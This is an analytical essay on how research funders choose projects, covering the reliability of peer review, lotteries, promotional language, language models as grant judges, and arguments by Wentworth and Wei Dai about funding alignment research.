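How much reviewers agree limits how accurate they can be. If two experts give unrelated scores to the same proposals, at most one of them can be tracking the proposals' value. Researchers usually measure agreement as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals rather than from who read them. A score's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. In the earlier model, a reading with noise N has a reliability of at least 1/(1 + N), so a reliability of 0.2 means noise of at least 4.

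*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of the question, found something similar in 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the funders. Averaging several reviews, as funders do, raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65, but reaching 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application. The disagreement mostly depended on which reviewer was assigned to which application. Hardly any came from reviewers who were consistently harsh or generous, so training reviewers to use the scale in the same way would not help much.

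Three earlier experiments tested whether a second set of reviewers would make the same choices. Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon published the most famous one in 1981. They sent new reviewers 150 proposals in solid-state physics, chemical dynamics and economics, half of which the US National Science Foundation had funded, and worked out which ones would have been funded based on the new reviews. About a quarter of the decisions changed, whereas tossing a coin would have changed half. They concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on its merits and the applicant's, and about half on chance.

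The second experiment was more discouraging. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 experienced NIH reviewers assess the same 25 applications and found no agreement about their quality. In an earlier part of the work, Pier (2017) described how four panels of these reviewers met to discuss the applications. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement among the reviewers' first scores was 0.08, according to slides by Carnes and Pier (2017). After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between the panels was −0.05, slightly below chance.

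A funder should not take a panel's consensus as a sign that the panel is right. Open Philanthropy's advisers on MIRI had talked to one another before giving similar ratings.

All 25 applications in Pier's study were good, though. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, a news report on the work, notes that NIH had funded some of them immediately and the rest after revision. A narrow range of quality also lowers agreement, because reviewers can't agree on very small differences. The Norwegian funders' data included rejected applications, so the low reliability there can't come only from studying successful ones.

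In the third experiment, the Dutch Research Council duplicated its panels for a 2018 competition for 800,000-euro awards in the social sciences and humanities. *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) compared how members of the regular and duplicate panels ranked the same pairs of applications. Some duplicate panellists did not get the full proposals. Those who did ranked a pair in the same order as a regular panellist 58.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If the scores follow bell curves, that means a correlation of about 0.28 between two panellists, similar to the Norwegian figures.

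The panellists had also scored the applicants' CVs and proposals separately, so this is one of the few direct comparisons relevant to premise 3, that evaluators can judge reasons better than results. They agreed on which applicant had the better CV 59.7% of the time, but on which had the better proposal only 53.4% of the time. In the earlier model, this implies noise of at least 2 in one panellist's reading of a CV and at least 8 in the reading of a proposal, the reverse of what premise 3 needs. The comparison rests on 367 pairs, many of them judged by the same panellists, so the six-point gap could be chance. Panellists might also agree about CVs because they share a respect for famous journals and universities, not because CVs are informative. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence against premise 3.

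Some funders report much higher agreement. In an Australian trial, two panels independently considered the same 60 applications for early-career fellowships and made the same funding decision on 83% of them. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a large European scheme, found that reviewers' scores were generally very close, and suggested that this was partly because the applications were so good. But close scores can be unreliable. The Norwegian funder whose reviewers differed least, the Foundation Dam, also had the lowest reliability, 0.18. Its reviewers gave nearly every application a similar mark, so small disagreements could change the ranking.

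### Physics and mathematics

There is very little evidence of this kind from theoretical physics and almost none from mathematics. The main result from physics is that reviewers in the Coles' experiment agreed no more about solid-state physics proposals than about economics proposals. Kuhn's account suggests that physicists should agree more, because they share a paradigm. Jonathan Cole's explanation was that proposals are at the edge of what a field knows, where even physicists disagree. If he is right, a settled field gives reviewers common standards for finished work but little help in choosing between proposals.

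Hesselberg and colleagues found the least disagreement between reviewers in mathematics and the natural sciences and the most in the humanities, but the gap was only 0.07 of a point on a seven-point scale. They grouped mathematics with the natural sciences, and nearly all the data came from a single funder. None of this shows whether the reviewers were right. Testing that would require following proposals for a decade or more to see what physicists or mathematicians thought of the work, and no large published study seems to have done so.

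Funders of physics and mathematics may predict success better than NIH, because their specialists can check some of the reasons in a proposal, or worse, because the best ideas in these fields can take decades to show their worth. The NIH figures don't show which is true.

### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

A funder can reduce random errors in review by asking more reviewers, but errors that always count against the same kind of proposal don't cancel out. Such errors probably count against novel proposals, because reviewers can find more to object to in work that departs from what they know.

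Kevin Boudreau and colleagues published the best experiment on this in 2016. They randomly assigned about 15 of 142 expert reviewers to each of 150 proposals for small research grants at a leading American medical school. Reviewers and applicants didn't know each other's identities. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its pairs of subject terms had never appeared together in the medical literature. Slightly novel proposals did well, but highly novel ones got worse scores. Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own specialism, which fits the idea that people who know a subject well see more of the problems in it.

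The experiment shows that reviewers penalise novelty. They may be right to do so, since most novel ideas fail, and Boudreau and colleagues did not track how the projects turned out. But a funder that wants a few great successes still has reason to worry, because a proposal that splits reviewers can have the same average score as one that everybody finds acceptable.

Scientists seem willing to take a risk on projects that divide reviewers. In an experiment that Richard Carson, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jeffrey Shrader reported in 2023, biomedical researchers chose between hypothetical projects based on their reviews. The researchers cared about the average score, but they also tended to prefer projects on which the reviewers disagreed. Funding agencies mostly go by the average and give no credit for disagreement.

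The one direct test of whether reviewer disagreement identifies better research found no link between disagreement and citations. Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, studied 227 projects that had won funding through the American Institute of Biological Sciences from a pool of 2,063 applications, with a median of ten reviewers each. Projects with better average scores received more citations, and the best-scored received about twice the norm for their field and year. The spread of the scores was not associated with the number of citations. Citations also varied no more among projects whose reviewers disagreed, although one would expect more variation if disagreement were a sign of risk.

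However, the study could not include the most interesting proposals. Only 11% of applications were funded, and one that a single reviewer loved and the others disliked had almost no chance, so disagreement in the sample mostly came from one reviewer giving a low score to a proposal the others admired. Such proposals are not the strange, neglected ideas that Karnofsky hoped hits-based giving would reach. The most successful project, with about a hundred times the usual number of citations, had a very good score of 1.3 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. An earlier analysis of the same grants, *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, had removed it as an outlier. Nintil criticises this, arguing that such outliers are what science funding is for.

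### Would closer experts do better?

Funders usually send a proposal to the people who know its subject best. In alignment, only a few dozen people may understand a given agenda, so these reviewers can be the applicant's friends and rivals. Funders would benefit from knowing how much accuracy they lose by asking reviewers who work slightly outside the agenda.

So far, the evidence that very close expertise helps reviewers is weak. Hesselberg and colleagues predicted that specialists would agree with one another more than general panel members did, but the specialists disagreed about 15% more. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, expertise did not affect how often pairs of reviewers agreed on which applications deserved funding. Specialists may notice more of the questions on which informed people differ. Their scores could then be less consistent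 but more accurate, and a study of agreement can't show whether they are.

*Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni, 2025) is the registration of a trial designed to measure reviewers' accuracy directly. Franzoni planned to compare the text of each proposal with each reviewer's publications, then randomly assign each reviewer a proposal either close to their work or further from it. The reviewers would predict how many publications, citations and press mentions the project would lead to, and Franzoni would compare their predictions with the actual numbers. She aimed to collect at least 490 predictions, all from biomedical scientists, and planned to finish in February 2026. The registration predates that and contains no results. Any findings will be about predicting countable outcomes in medicine, so a funder of agent foundations could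 use them only as a hint.

### Drawing lots among the good proposals

If reviewers can't rank the better proposals, a funder could use a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject the weak applications and the funder picks winners at random from the rest. Fang and Casadevall proposed one for NIH in *Research Funding* (2016), and New Zealand's Health Research Council had already adopted a lottery for its Explorer Grants, which support unusual ideas. EPSRC's rules also allow one for small mathematics grants.

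The case for a lottery depends on reviewers being better at rejecting weak applications than at ranking strong ones, and there is some evidence that they are. In the study of reviewer expertise, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications and only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of that gap arises because most applications fall below the line, so two reviewers will often agree on those by chance. A lottery also saves reviewers' time and makes explicit the chance that already exists in selection. Valdivia (2021) similarly argues in *A Lottery for the Republic of Science* that American agencies can't fully meet their duty to award grants on merit alone when peer review introduces both chance and bias.

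Even a weak correlation between scores and citations can be worth using, though, if citations are what the funder wants. In Fang and colleagues' data, each percentile point worse went with about 9.6 fewer citations. Suppose a funder could afford half of the grants with scores of 20 or better. Choosing the better-scored half instead of a random half would improve the average score by about five points, which corresponds to roughly 48 more citations per grant. That is about a sixth of the 291 citations that the average grant had in Li and Agha's data. Much of the gain comes from the very best scores, so a funder could keep part of it by funding the top few outright and drawing lots for the rest, as EPSRC's rules allow.

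In *Distributed Peer Review*, the psychologist Stafford accepts that luck plays a large part in funding but thinks funders should try to improve reviewing before they give up on it. He worked on a trial at the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany in which applicants reviewed one another's proposals. By his team's analysis, the scores varied so much that no number of extra reviews would have produced a stable ranking. He suspects that reviewers applied different standards, with some caring most about methods and others about possible impact, and that clearer instructions could reduce these differences a lot. If he is right, part of what looks like chance is disagreement about what the funder wants to support, and the funder could settle some of it by stating its priorities.

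Applicants seem fairly willing to accept a lottery. Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed people who had applied for New Zealand's Explorer Grants, and 63% of the 126 who replied favoured a lottery for those grants, though only 40% favoured one for other kinds of grant. Most said the lottery had not changed how they prepared their applications, so it may not save applicants much time.

A lottery is harder to run in a pre-paradigmatic field because somebody still has to decide which proposals are good enough to enter. NIH reviewers share an idea of what a fatal flaw looks like, but rival schools may see one in each other's basic assumptions, as the early students of light and electricity might have done. If a panel admitted only proposals that all its members thought sound, it would mostly admit those that fit the dominant school's beliefs, and drawing lots afterwards would not bring back the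 rest. A funder could avoid this by admitting any proposal that at least one competent reviewer would defend, though the lottery would then include more bad projects.

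## Does a written case for a project help reviewers choose better?

Premise 2 of the argument for rewarding reasons is that well-reasoned problem choice goes with valuable work. The NIH evidence on overall scores can't show whether this is true, because a reviewer's overall score mixes opinions of the question, the plan and the applicant. Nobody has tested the premise directly, but several experiments have tested something close to parts of it.

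### Taking the proposal away

The Dutch panels whose members agreed more about CVs than about proposals were part of an experiment on whether proposals matter. Simsek and colleagues reasoned that a proposal can improve a funder's decisions only if it changes them. Each of the 182 applications went to two of 58 regular panellists, whose scores counted, and to two of 41 shadow panellists, whose scores did not. Twenty randomly chosen shadow panellists got the CV and the full proposal, and the other 21 got the CV and a one-paragraph summary of the research.

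If the full text is informative, shadow panellists who read it should agree with the regular panel more often than those who did not. Agreement on rankings was 58.9% with the full text and 55.2% without it, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 43% of the time. On a second measure, the distance between two panellists' scores for the same application, those who read the full text were marginally further from the regular panel.

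The experiment was too small to show that proposals make no difference. Its p-value implies a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points, so the true gap could plausibly be between −5 and 13 points. Even if panellists without the text had agreed with the regular panel no more often than if they had tossed a coin, an experiment of this size would have missed the difference about half the time. Simsek and colleagues acknowledge the limited power, and note that their best estimate of four points is small compared with the advantage of happening to draw two favourable panellists.

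The result is also weak evidence against stated motivations, because the summary may have contained one. A paragraph is long enough to state a goal, an obstacle and why the project bears on it. The second group mostly lacked the detailed plan. If anything, the experiment suggests that a funder could ask for the reasons in a few hundred words, as Open Philanthropy did in 2025, and lose little in the first round of selection.

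The experiment covered only that first cut. Outside experts later read the surviving proposals, and the awards went to individuals, with the CV and the proposal each counting for 40% of the score. More importantly, Simsek and colleagues compared rankings, not what the applicants went on to do. Two panellists who each learned something true but different from a proposal might agree less than two who looked only at the CV.

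### Why the question matters, or how to answer it

Until 2025, NIH reviewers marked a project's significance (why the question matters) separately from its approach. In the figures from Eblen and colleagues, the overall score followed the approach mark more closely than the significance mark. Reviewers marked each criterion from 1 (best) to 9, and the overall score ran from 10 to 90. The last two columns give the effect of a one-point improvement when the other four marks stay the same.

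| Criterion | Correlation with overall score | Improvement in overall score | Odds of funding multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0.84 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Significance | 0.68 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Innovation | 0.61 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Investigators | 0.53 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Environment | 0.44 | −0.2 | 0.9 |

Reviewers thought most of the applications addressed something important. The median score for significance was about 3, and half of the applications scored within 1.2 points of each other. Scores for approach had a median of 4.3 and varied much more, so they distinguished more between applications. Similarly, *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)*, a study of awards for early-career cancer researchers, found that the research plan score correlated most closely with the overall score, at 0.78.

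This makes sense in medicine, where everyone agrees that cancer matters. In a field whose members disagree about which problems are worth solving, scores for significance might vary much more, and reviewers might have to rely on them. No comparable data exist for such a field.

The marks for significance and approach were also correlated (0.72), so a reviewer who liked the plan may have marked the question more generously, or the reverse.

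Neither column of effects shows which mark better predicts a project's success, because the outcome in both is an NIH decision. Comparing the funded projects' papers with each mark could test this, but nearly all funded applications had good marks for significance, and that narrow range would make the significance mark look less informative than it is. No large published study seems to have made the comparison.

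### NIH's new form

NIH has since reorganised the criteria. For most research grant applications due on or after 25 January 2025, reviewers give one score for the importance of the research, which combines significance and innovation, and another for rigour and feasibility. According to NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, they no longer score the team and its institution. They only state whether the expertise and resources are appropriate for the project, explaining any gaps.

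NIH (2023) gave two reasons for simplifying its review framework: reviewers found the old process too complex, and applicants' reputations might have undue influence. Most of the 800 or more people and societies that responded to its consultation supported the change. Edge for Scholars' reviewer guide, *Evaluating Applications Under NIH’s Simplified Review Framework for Research Project Grants* (2025), summarises the two marks as "Should it be done?" and "Can it be done well?"

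The first question comes close to requiring a stated motivation, because reviewers must assess whether the project addresses an important gap and evaluate the "rationale for undertaking the study". Like the physics agencies' criteria, these include no question about what would show that the applicant had picked the wrong problem. Results also affect the judgment of importance, because reviewers consider preliminary data when they decide whether the background justifies the study.

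Removing the investigator score may change less than NIH hopes. In the older data, that score had little separate connection with funding, with an odds ratio of 1.0, or 1.4 after Eblen and colleagues also adjusted for factors such as career stage. But it correlated with the approach score at 0.66, so a famous name may have helped mostly by making the plan look better, and reviewers still see the name. NIH also has no formula for combining the scores, so each reviewer can keep giving method the most weight. Comparing overall scores from before and after 2025 would show whether importance now counts for more.

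### Hiding the applicant

Some funders have hidden applicants' identities from reviewers. In the NSF's "Big Pitch", which *Science* reported on in 2012, applicants in molecular and cellular biology wrote a conventional proposal and a two-page version without names. One panel judged the full proposals and another judged the anonymous versions, and the two panels preferred markedly different projects.

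The Big Pitch hid applicants' names, but it also shortened the proposals and used different reviewers, so it can't show which of these changes led the panels to choose differently, or whether reputation had swayed the conventional panel. Separate panels often disagree even when they read identical documents, as Pier's four panels did. The trial also didn't establish which panel's favourites were better.

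The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has run the Villum Experiment since 2017 to fund unorthodox ideas in science and technology that ordinary review would probably reject. Reviewers don't know who the applicants are, and the foundation has let each reviewer guarantee funding for one favourite, which protects proposals that divide reviewers. To find out whether this process picks better projects, the foundation would need to compare its winners with those a conventional panel would have chosen from the same applications.

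A funder loses more by ignoring an applicant's record in a settled field than in a pre-paradigmatic one. In the earlier model, relying on the reasons alone, rather than on both reasons and results, lowers the correlation between a funder's estimates and true value from 0.85 to 0.58 in the settled field, but only from 0.65 to 0.58 in the pre-paradigmatic field. Hiding the applicant's identity could even help in the pre-paradigmatic field if reviewers would otherwise let reputation influence how they read the reasons without noticing.

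Anonymity is harder to keep in a small field, though. If only a few dozen people understand an agenda, they can often tell who wrote a careful statement of why a problem matters. A funder could still use reviewers from a neighbouring field, who wouldn't recognise the argument.

### What panels make of clear writing

Funding panels in the humanities and social sciences regularly choose between projects without an agreed measure of success. For *How Professors Think* (2009), the sociologist Michèle Lamont interviewed 81 panellists and programme officers from 12 such panels in the United States, and sat in on three of the panels' meetings.

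Some disciplines agreed more than others about what made work good. Historians mostly thought they could recognise good work, which they described as careful craft. Economists relied on mathematics to separate strong proposals from weak ones. Literary scholars disagreed about whether quality was in the work or only in the reader's judgement. Mixed panels tried to judge each proposal by its own discipline's standards and deferred to whoever knew the subject best.

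Panellists cared a lot about clarity for two reasons, which a funder should keep separate. A clear proposal let a historian follow an anthropologist's argument well enough to question it, and the case for stated motivations depends on this benefit. Panellists also judged the applicants themselves, taking clear writing as a sign of a clear mind. Habryka made the same inference about Alex Turner. The inference may be sound, but it favours people who have been taught to write academic prose well.

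Lamont studied how panels reach decisions their members regard as fair, and she did not check whether the clearest proposals led to the best books. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, cites her work to support a similar point about finished papers. Reviewers seldom rerun an analysis, so they judge its plausibility from indirect signs such as the choice of methods and the quality of the argument.

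Asking explicitly for reasons doesn't guarantee that reviewers will judge them consistently. In *Reviewers' Interpretation and Application of Research Quality Criteria in Grant Peer Review*, Claus examined 45 proposals for large research programmes on food security. Three reviewers scored each proposal from 0 to 3 on a long list of criteria, including the overall theory of change, which is the closest equivalent to a stated motivation in any of these studies.

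Claus called a panel consistent if its three scores lay within a point of one another. By this standard, 24.4% of panels were inconsistent on the theory of change, one of the criteria that reviewers applied least consistently. The standard was easy to meet. If reviewers had ignored the proposals and scored at random, giving a 1 20% of the time, a 2 50% of the time and a 3 30% of the time, about 27% of panels would have been inconsistent. So the figure doesn't show that the reviewers could tell a good theory of change from a bad one. In interviews, reviewers attributed disagreements partly to their different disciplines, which they considered useful, and partly to different interpretations of the criteria, which a funder could reduce by defining the criteria better.

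### Reasons and enthusiasm

Reviewers could also be responding to the wording of a case instead of its content. In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) searched 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, for 139 promotional words, such as "unique" and "revolutionary". The typical proposal had about one such word per hundred. After accounting for the applicant's record and other differences, the estimated chance of funding rose from 11% for the least promotional proposals to 21% for the most. Around 3,200 proposals to NIH and NSF from one American university showed a similar pattern.

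By contrast, a proposal's readability and novelty had little or no connection with funding. Peng and colleagues measured novelty by how unusual a proposal's combinations of cited work were. The promotional words that the funder rewarded did carry some information about the project, since more novel proposals used more of them.

Proposals with 2% promotional words also led to about one more paper each than those with 1%, and the papers appeared in journals with a higher average impact factor (8.6 compared with 6.9). An impact factor is the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles, so it doesn't show how much anyone used a particular paper. Editors may like confident writing for the same reasons that grant reviewers do.

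These results have at least two possible explanations. Researchers with better projects may be more enthusiastic about them, in which case removing the adjectives would change nothing. Or the adjectives themselves may sway reviewers. Peng and colleagues replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms and found that the proposals sounded less positive, but they measured this with a language model trained to detect sentiment. They did not show the two versions to reviewers, which would settle the matter.

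The count also doesn't cleanly separate wording from reasons. Its list includes "important", "key", "rigorous" and "first", so an applicant who explains that a problem is the key obstacle to an important goal scores as promotional, and so does one who says what the team will do in the first year. The link between promotional language and funding may therefore partly reflect applicants explaining why their work matters.

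A funder might also worry that rewarding confident language would favour men. *Cross-sectional analysis of self-promotional language in texts of grant proposals across gender* (Heyard, Lim and Jorstad, 2025) found no evidence that men and women used such language differently in 8,150 Swiss life science proposals. Some of the proposals came from a scheme that funds unconventional research and hides applicants' identities.

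### Language models as judges

If a language model could judge reasons well, a funder could cheaply score thousands of motivations without knowing the applicants. So far, researchers have mostly tested whether models agree with human reviewers.

Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, used 142 applications for medical fellowships from 1994, which are public under Swedish law. The original panels had scored the research question, the method and the applicant's competence separately, from 0 to 4. Sandström and Thelwall removed personal details and had several openly available language models score each application five times on the same scales.

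The models' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.22 on average, and at 0.33 for the best model. When two panels scored the same application, their scores correlated at 0.62, though this is based on only 26 applications. The models did about as well from the title and summary as from the full proposal, which fits the Dutch result. The models' scores also tended to match the experts' marks for the applicant's competence, though the models had no information about the applicant beyond the text. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the models were guessing from patterns rather than evaluating the proposals.

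These were medium-sized models that a funder could run on its own computers, and much stronger ones now exist. A stronger model has already done better on finished work. In *Just Ask the Model*, GPT-5 Pro rated 60 working papers in economics and social science, and its rankings agreed with the experts' at least as well as the experts agreed with each other.

But a model's agreement with reviewers is useful only to the extent that the reviewers are right. A model that reproduced NIH panels' scores perfectly would predict citations as modestly as they do, and would also favor method over importance. Testing a model against later outcomes is difficult because its training data may include how an old project turned out. Sandström and Thelwall think this is unlikely for obscure fellowship applications, but it would be a serious problem for famous work such as Bell's theorem.

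Models can already save reviewers' time. The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" uses them to pick out weak applications, which two people then check briefly. If both agree that an application is weak, the foundation rejects it without a full review.

### The study nobody has done

Boudreau reviewed 52 published experiments on working peer review systems and found that the interventions often changed what reviewers did without much changing their judgements. Who the reviewers were mattered more. None of the experiments could compare those judgements with the true quality of the work.

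A recent trial of how reviewers reason has the same limit, since it will compare scores and hypothetical funding decisions, not the projects' success. In the trial, registered in *Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Bento, 2025), some reviewers list a project's possible outcomes, rate the value of each from 0 to 10 and estimate its probability before filling in the usual form. Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the products gives a version of the expected gain in Fischer's formula for promising research. The plan covers 133 proposals, each with three ordinary reviewers and one using the new method, and the registration gives no results. The last reviewer to start on each proposal uses the new method, so any difference might partly reflect how late reviewers differ from prompt ones.

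AIBS's *Our Bibliography of Peer Review Literature* lists 51 works under validation and impact. None of their titles mentions scoring the reasons for a project separately, though one of the works could still include such a study. A funder that ran one on old applications would need to include the rejected ones. One group of reviewers would score only the passages that explain the choice of problem, with names removed, and a second group would score only the applicants' earlier results. Specialists from rival schools of thought who had seen neither set of scores would then judge what each project had been worth.

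If reasons correlated with value at 0.58 and results at 0.45, as in the model, the study would need about 440 projects for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even with a perfect measure of value. AISI's Alignment Project has 60, which is far too few. Because AISI can follow only the small fraction of applicants it funded, it would have slightly more than a 50% chance of finding any link between reasons and success.

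Researchers could do a smaller version of this study now, using the Swedish archive. The panels scored the research questions separately, and more than thirty years of the applicants' later careers can be compared with those scores. With 142 applications, a researcher would probably detect a correlation of 0.23 or more. The original marks are suspect because the panels knew who was applying, and a 1997 analysis by Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold found that women had to be much more productive than men to get the same scores. New reviewers could score the questions again without names, but few could ignore the medical discoveries made since 1994.

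## What happens when funders reward well-argued proposals?

Applicants adapt to whatever a funder rewards. Even if researchers with good reasons do better work today, the connection could weaken once stating reasons clearly becomes the way to win a grant. Premise 4 is that it would not weaken enough to matter. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people have a reason to aim at it. This applies to results too, so a funder has to compare the damage from rewarding reasons with the damage from rewarding results.

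### Easy problems and visible output

Wentworth (2024) argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that rewarding visible output caused much of what he thinks has gone wrong in alignment research. He imagined two newcomers on short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when it could fool the sensors people rely on. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, realizes she has no way to make progress on it, and moves to technical work on AI policy. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other, and after the same few months he has some toy results and a sense of progress. Funders can see that Bob has produced something but can hardly tell whether it matters, so they renew his grant.

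A field can drift toward easy problems even if everyone in it is sensible and honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 researchers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that at each renewal 80% of those on easy problems continue but only 40% of those on hard ones do. After three renewals, about 26 people remain on easy problems and 3 on hard ones. The result is the same whether the easy problems are valuable or worthless.

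Wentworth calls this streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He also thinks many researchers turn away from hard problems before any funder influences them. In his example, Carol briefly sees that a fooled sensor would leave her without reliable feedback, can't think of anywhere to start, and goes back to an easier version of the problem, which she justifies afterwards.

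A funder that considered reasons as well as results could treat Alice better, because a careful account of why a problem is hard to solve is worth paying for. One commenter on the post urged researchers to write up such failures so that others don't repeat them. But Alice left partly by her own choice, and no funder made Carol turn away from the hard problems. Wentworth's remedy was to recruit people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, who he says tend to see how to start on these problems.

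Wentworth assumed that most alignment researchers are streetlighting, and said that arguing the point properly would take hundreds of pages. He also allowed that the easy problems might be the right ones. One commenter argued that nobody has shown debate to be a dead end, and that people often abandon practical methods at the first apparent obstacle. Another guessed that sticking with hopeless problems had been as big a mistake as streetlighting, since many agendas that leading researchers pursued in 2018 have made little progress. Wentworth also blamed student clubs for recruiting undergraduates without the necessary skills. A commenter from MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, replied that only about 20% of its recent participants were undergraduates.

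One commenter recalled that many academics ignored work behind today's language models, including OpenAI's GPT-2 and its research on how performance improves with scale, because making a model bigger didn't seem novel. They could read both the results and the reasons, and they undervalued both. In a later review of *The Field of AI Alignment*, a reader argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible attention to what researchers can solve, and that he was mostly complaining about other people's taste. The evidence on both sides is anecdotal. Wentworth describes a plausible mechanism, but nobody has measured how much of the field it explains.

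Rewarding results can also steer money toward topics that have already been funded. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) compares a researcher who wants to know how AI-driven news systems serve a small language with one who studies a widely used English-language system. The English project already has data, measures and preliminary results, while the small-language project might need a year to create them. If panels keep choosing the readier project, the small language will stay neglected because it was neglected before. This is a strong case for weighing reasons, because a researcher can state a question clearly long before anyone has the means to answer it.

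### Applicants learn the expected story

A funder that pays for reasons selects for problems that are easy to justify to that funder. Wentworth's post contains an example, though he used it to explain something else. He imagines the chief executive of an AI company choosing between two safety thinkers, both clearly clever. One thinks alignment is so hard that racing to build advanced AI can't be safe. The other's view can be stretched to permit the race, and the company adopts the stretched version. The chief executive has rewarded an argument rather than a result, and chose the argument that suited him. Grantmakers also have views about which problems matter, and applicants can find out what those views are.

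If a funder asks what would show that a problem was a poor choice, a few applicants will think about it for the first time and choose a better problem. Others will explain a good choice more clearly. Applicants do damage when they learn the expected story and attach it to work they would have done anyway. Another commenter wondered whether researchers really flinch from hard problems, and a third answered that people used to be more open about it. They would admit that the real problems were too hard, work on something else, and seek funding for it as vaguely related to safety. Open Philanthropy had a similar worry after the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition.

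The damage probably grows with the size of the reward. The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik showed in *Muddled Information* (2019) that when people differ in their skill at gaming a measure, raising the stakes makes the measure reflect that skill more and the underlying quality less. So a funder should be wary of giving reasons as much weight as they seem to deserve.

In the earlier model of a pre-paradigmatic field, reasons deserved twice the weight of results. Now suppose that polishing adds an error to the reasons, with a standard deviation equal to the weight of reasons relative to results. The standard deviation is 0, meaning no polishing, if the funder ignores reasons, 1 if it weighs them equally with results, and 2 if it gives them double weight.

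| Weight on reasons relative to results | Correlation of scores with true value, no polishing | Correlation with polishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

With polishing, equal weights do much better than double weight on reasons, and ignoring reasons does worst. The amount of polishing is made up, and no study seems to have measured how quickly it grows when a funder raises the reward. But the example shows that premise 4 can be partly true. Rewarding reasons may weaken their link with value without destroying it. If so, the funder should reward them less than it otherwise would.

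Rewarding well-argued proposals also favours people who already know what the funder expects. One commenter on Wentworth's post was a doctoral student in physics who had followed the discussion for years and wanted to work on alignment, but had no concrete research idea. The student's only lead was MATS, and the student feared it would mean doing streetlight research. A funder that insists on a full stated motivation would turn this person away. Another commenter thought someone like that might do better with about $30,000 a year to think about the problem from scratch. A funder making that grant would have to judge the person, because there would be no stated reasons or results to judge.

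### Problems that leaders can understand

In November 2025 Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, applied the word "legible" to safety problems rather than proposals, with a different meaning. Dai called a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and are therefore unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while they can see it is unsolved. An illegible problem is one they might overlook.

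Dai argued that work on legible problems, the ones leaders recognize, may have little or even negative value for preventing a catastrophe. Solving such a problem removes an obstacle to release, so powerful AI arrives sooner and researchers have less time for illegible problems, which leaders don't see. Work on illegible problems does not speed up release. Dai thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for a solution.

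Suppose researchers need five years to solve the legible problems and eight to solve an important illegible one. Companies release a powerful system as soon as they see no open problem, so the system is in use for three dangerous years before anyone solves the illegible problem. If extra money lets researchers finish the legible work in four years, the dangerous period grows to four years. If someone instead gets leaders to understand the illegible problem, the companies wait eight years and the dangerous period disappears. But if the companies would release the system after four years even with known problems unsolved, the extra money is useful because the legible problems would be solved in time.

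Many of the objections were about whether companies wait for known problems to be solved before releasing models. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself MechaHitler. Others thought that companies already release new models despite well-known alignment problems. Dai also reported Paul Christiano's counterargument that researchers may have to solve some legible problems first, because learning to align current models builds the knowledge needed to align much more capable ones. Another commenter distrusted any argument that people shouldn't do something good because others might respond badly, but suspected that progress on legible problems often makes illegible ones worse, and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as the main example. Several people asked for examples of illegible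 problems, which Dai had left out and later supplied.

Dai's argument is about which problems to fund, and a funder could accept it and still reward clear reasons, because an applicant can argue clearly for a problem that no company leader has heard of. Proposals about familiar problems may often seem clearer, though. Dai expects problems that are obscure to leaders to be obscure to funders too, and therefore neglected. If reviewers give the best marks to problems they already recognise, rewarding clear reasons will push money towards the problems Dai thinks need it least. But if Dai is right, an applicant who makes an obscure problem clear to a sceptical reviewer has done something valuable, even if the funder rejects the project.

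### When good writing costs nothing

Since 2023, anyone has been able to produce fluent, tailored text in seconds. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines how this changed job applications on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for one-off coding tasks. Applicants submit a short proposal and a price. Before language models became common, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely to the job raised an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers were right to value tailoring because it reflected effort, and applicants who made the effort were more likely to finish the job. After language models became common, employers would pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish.

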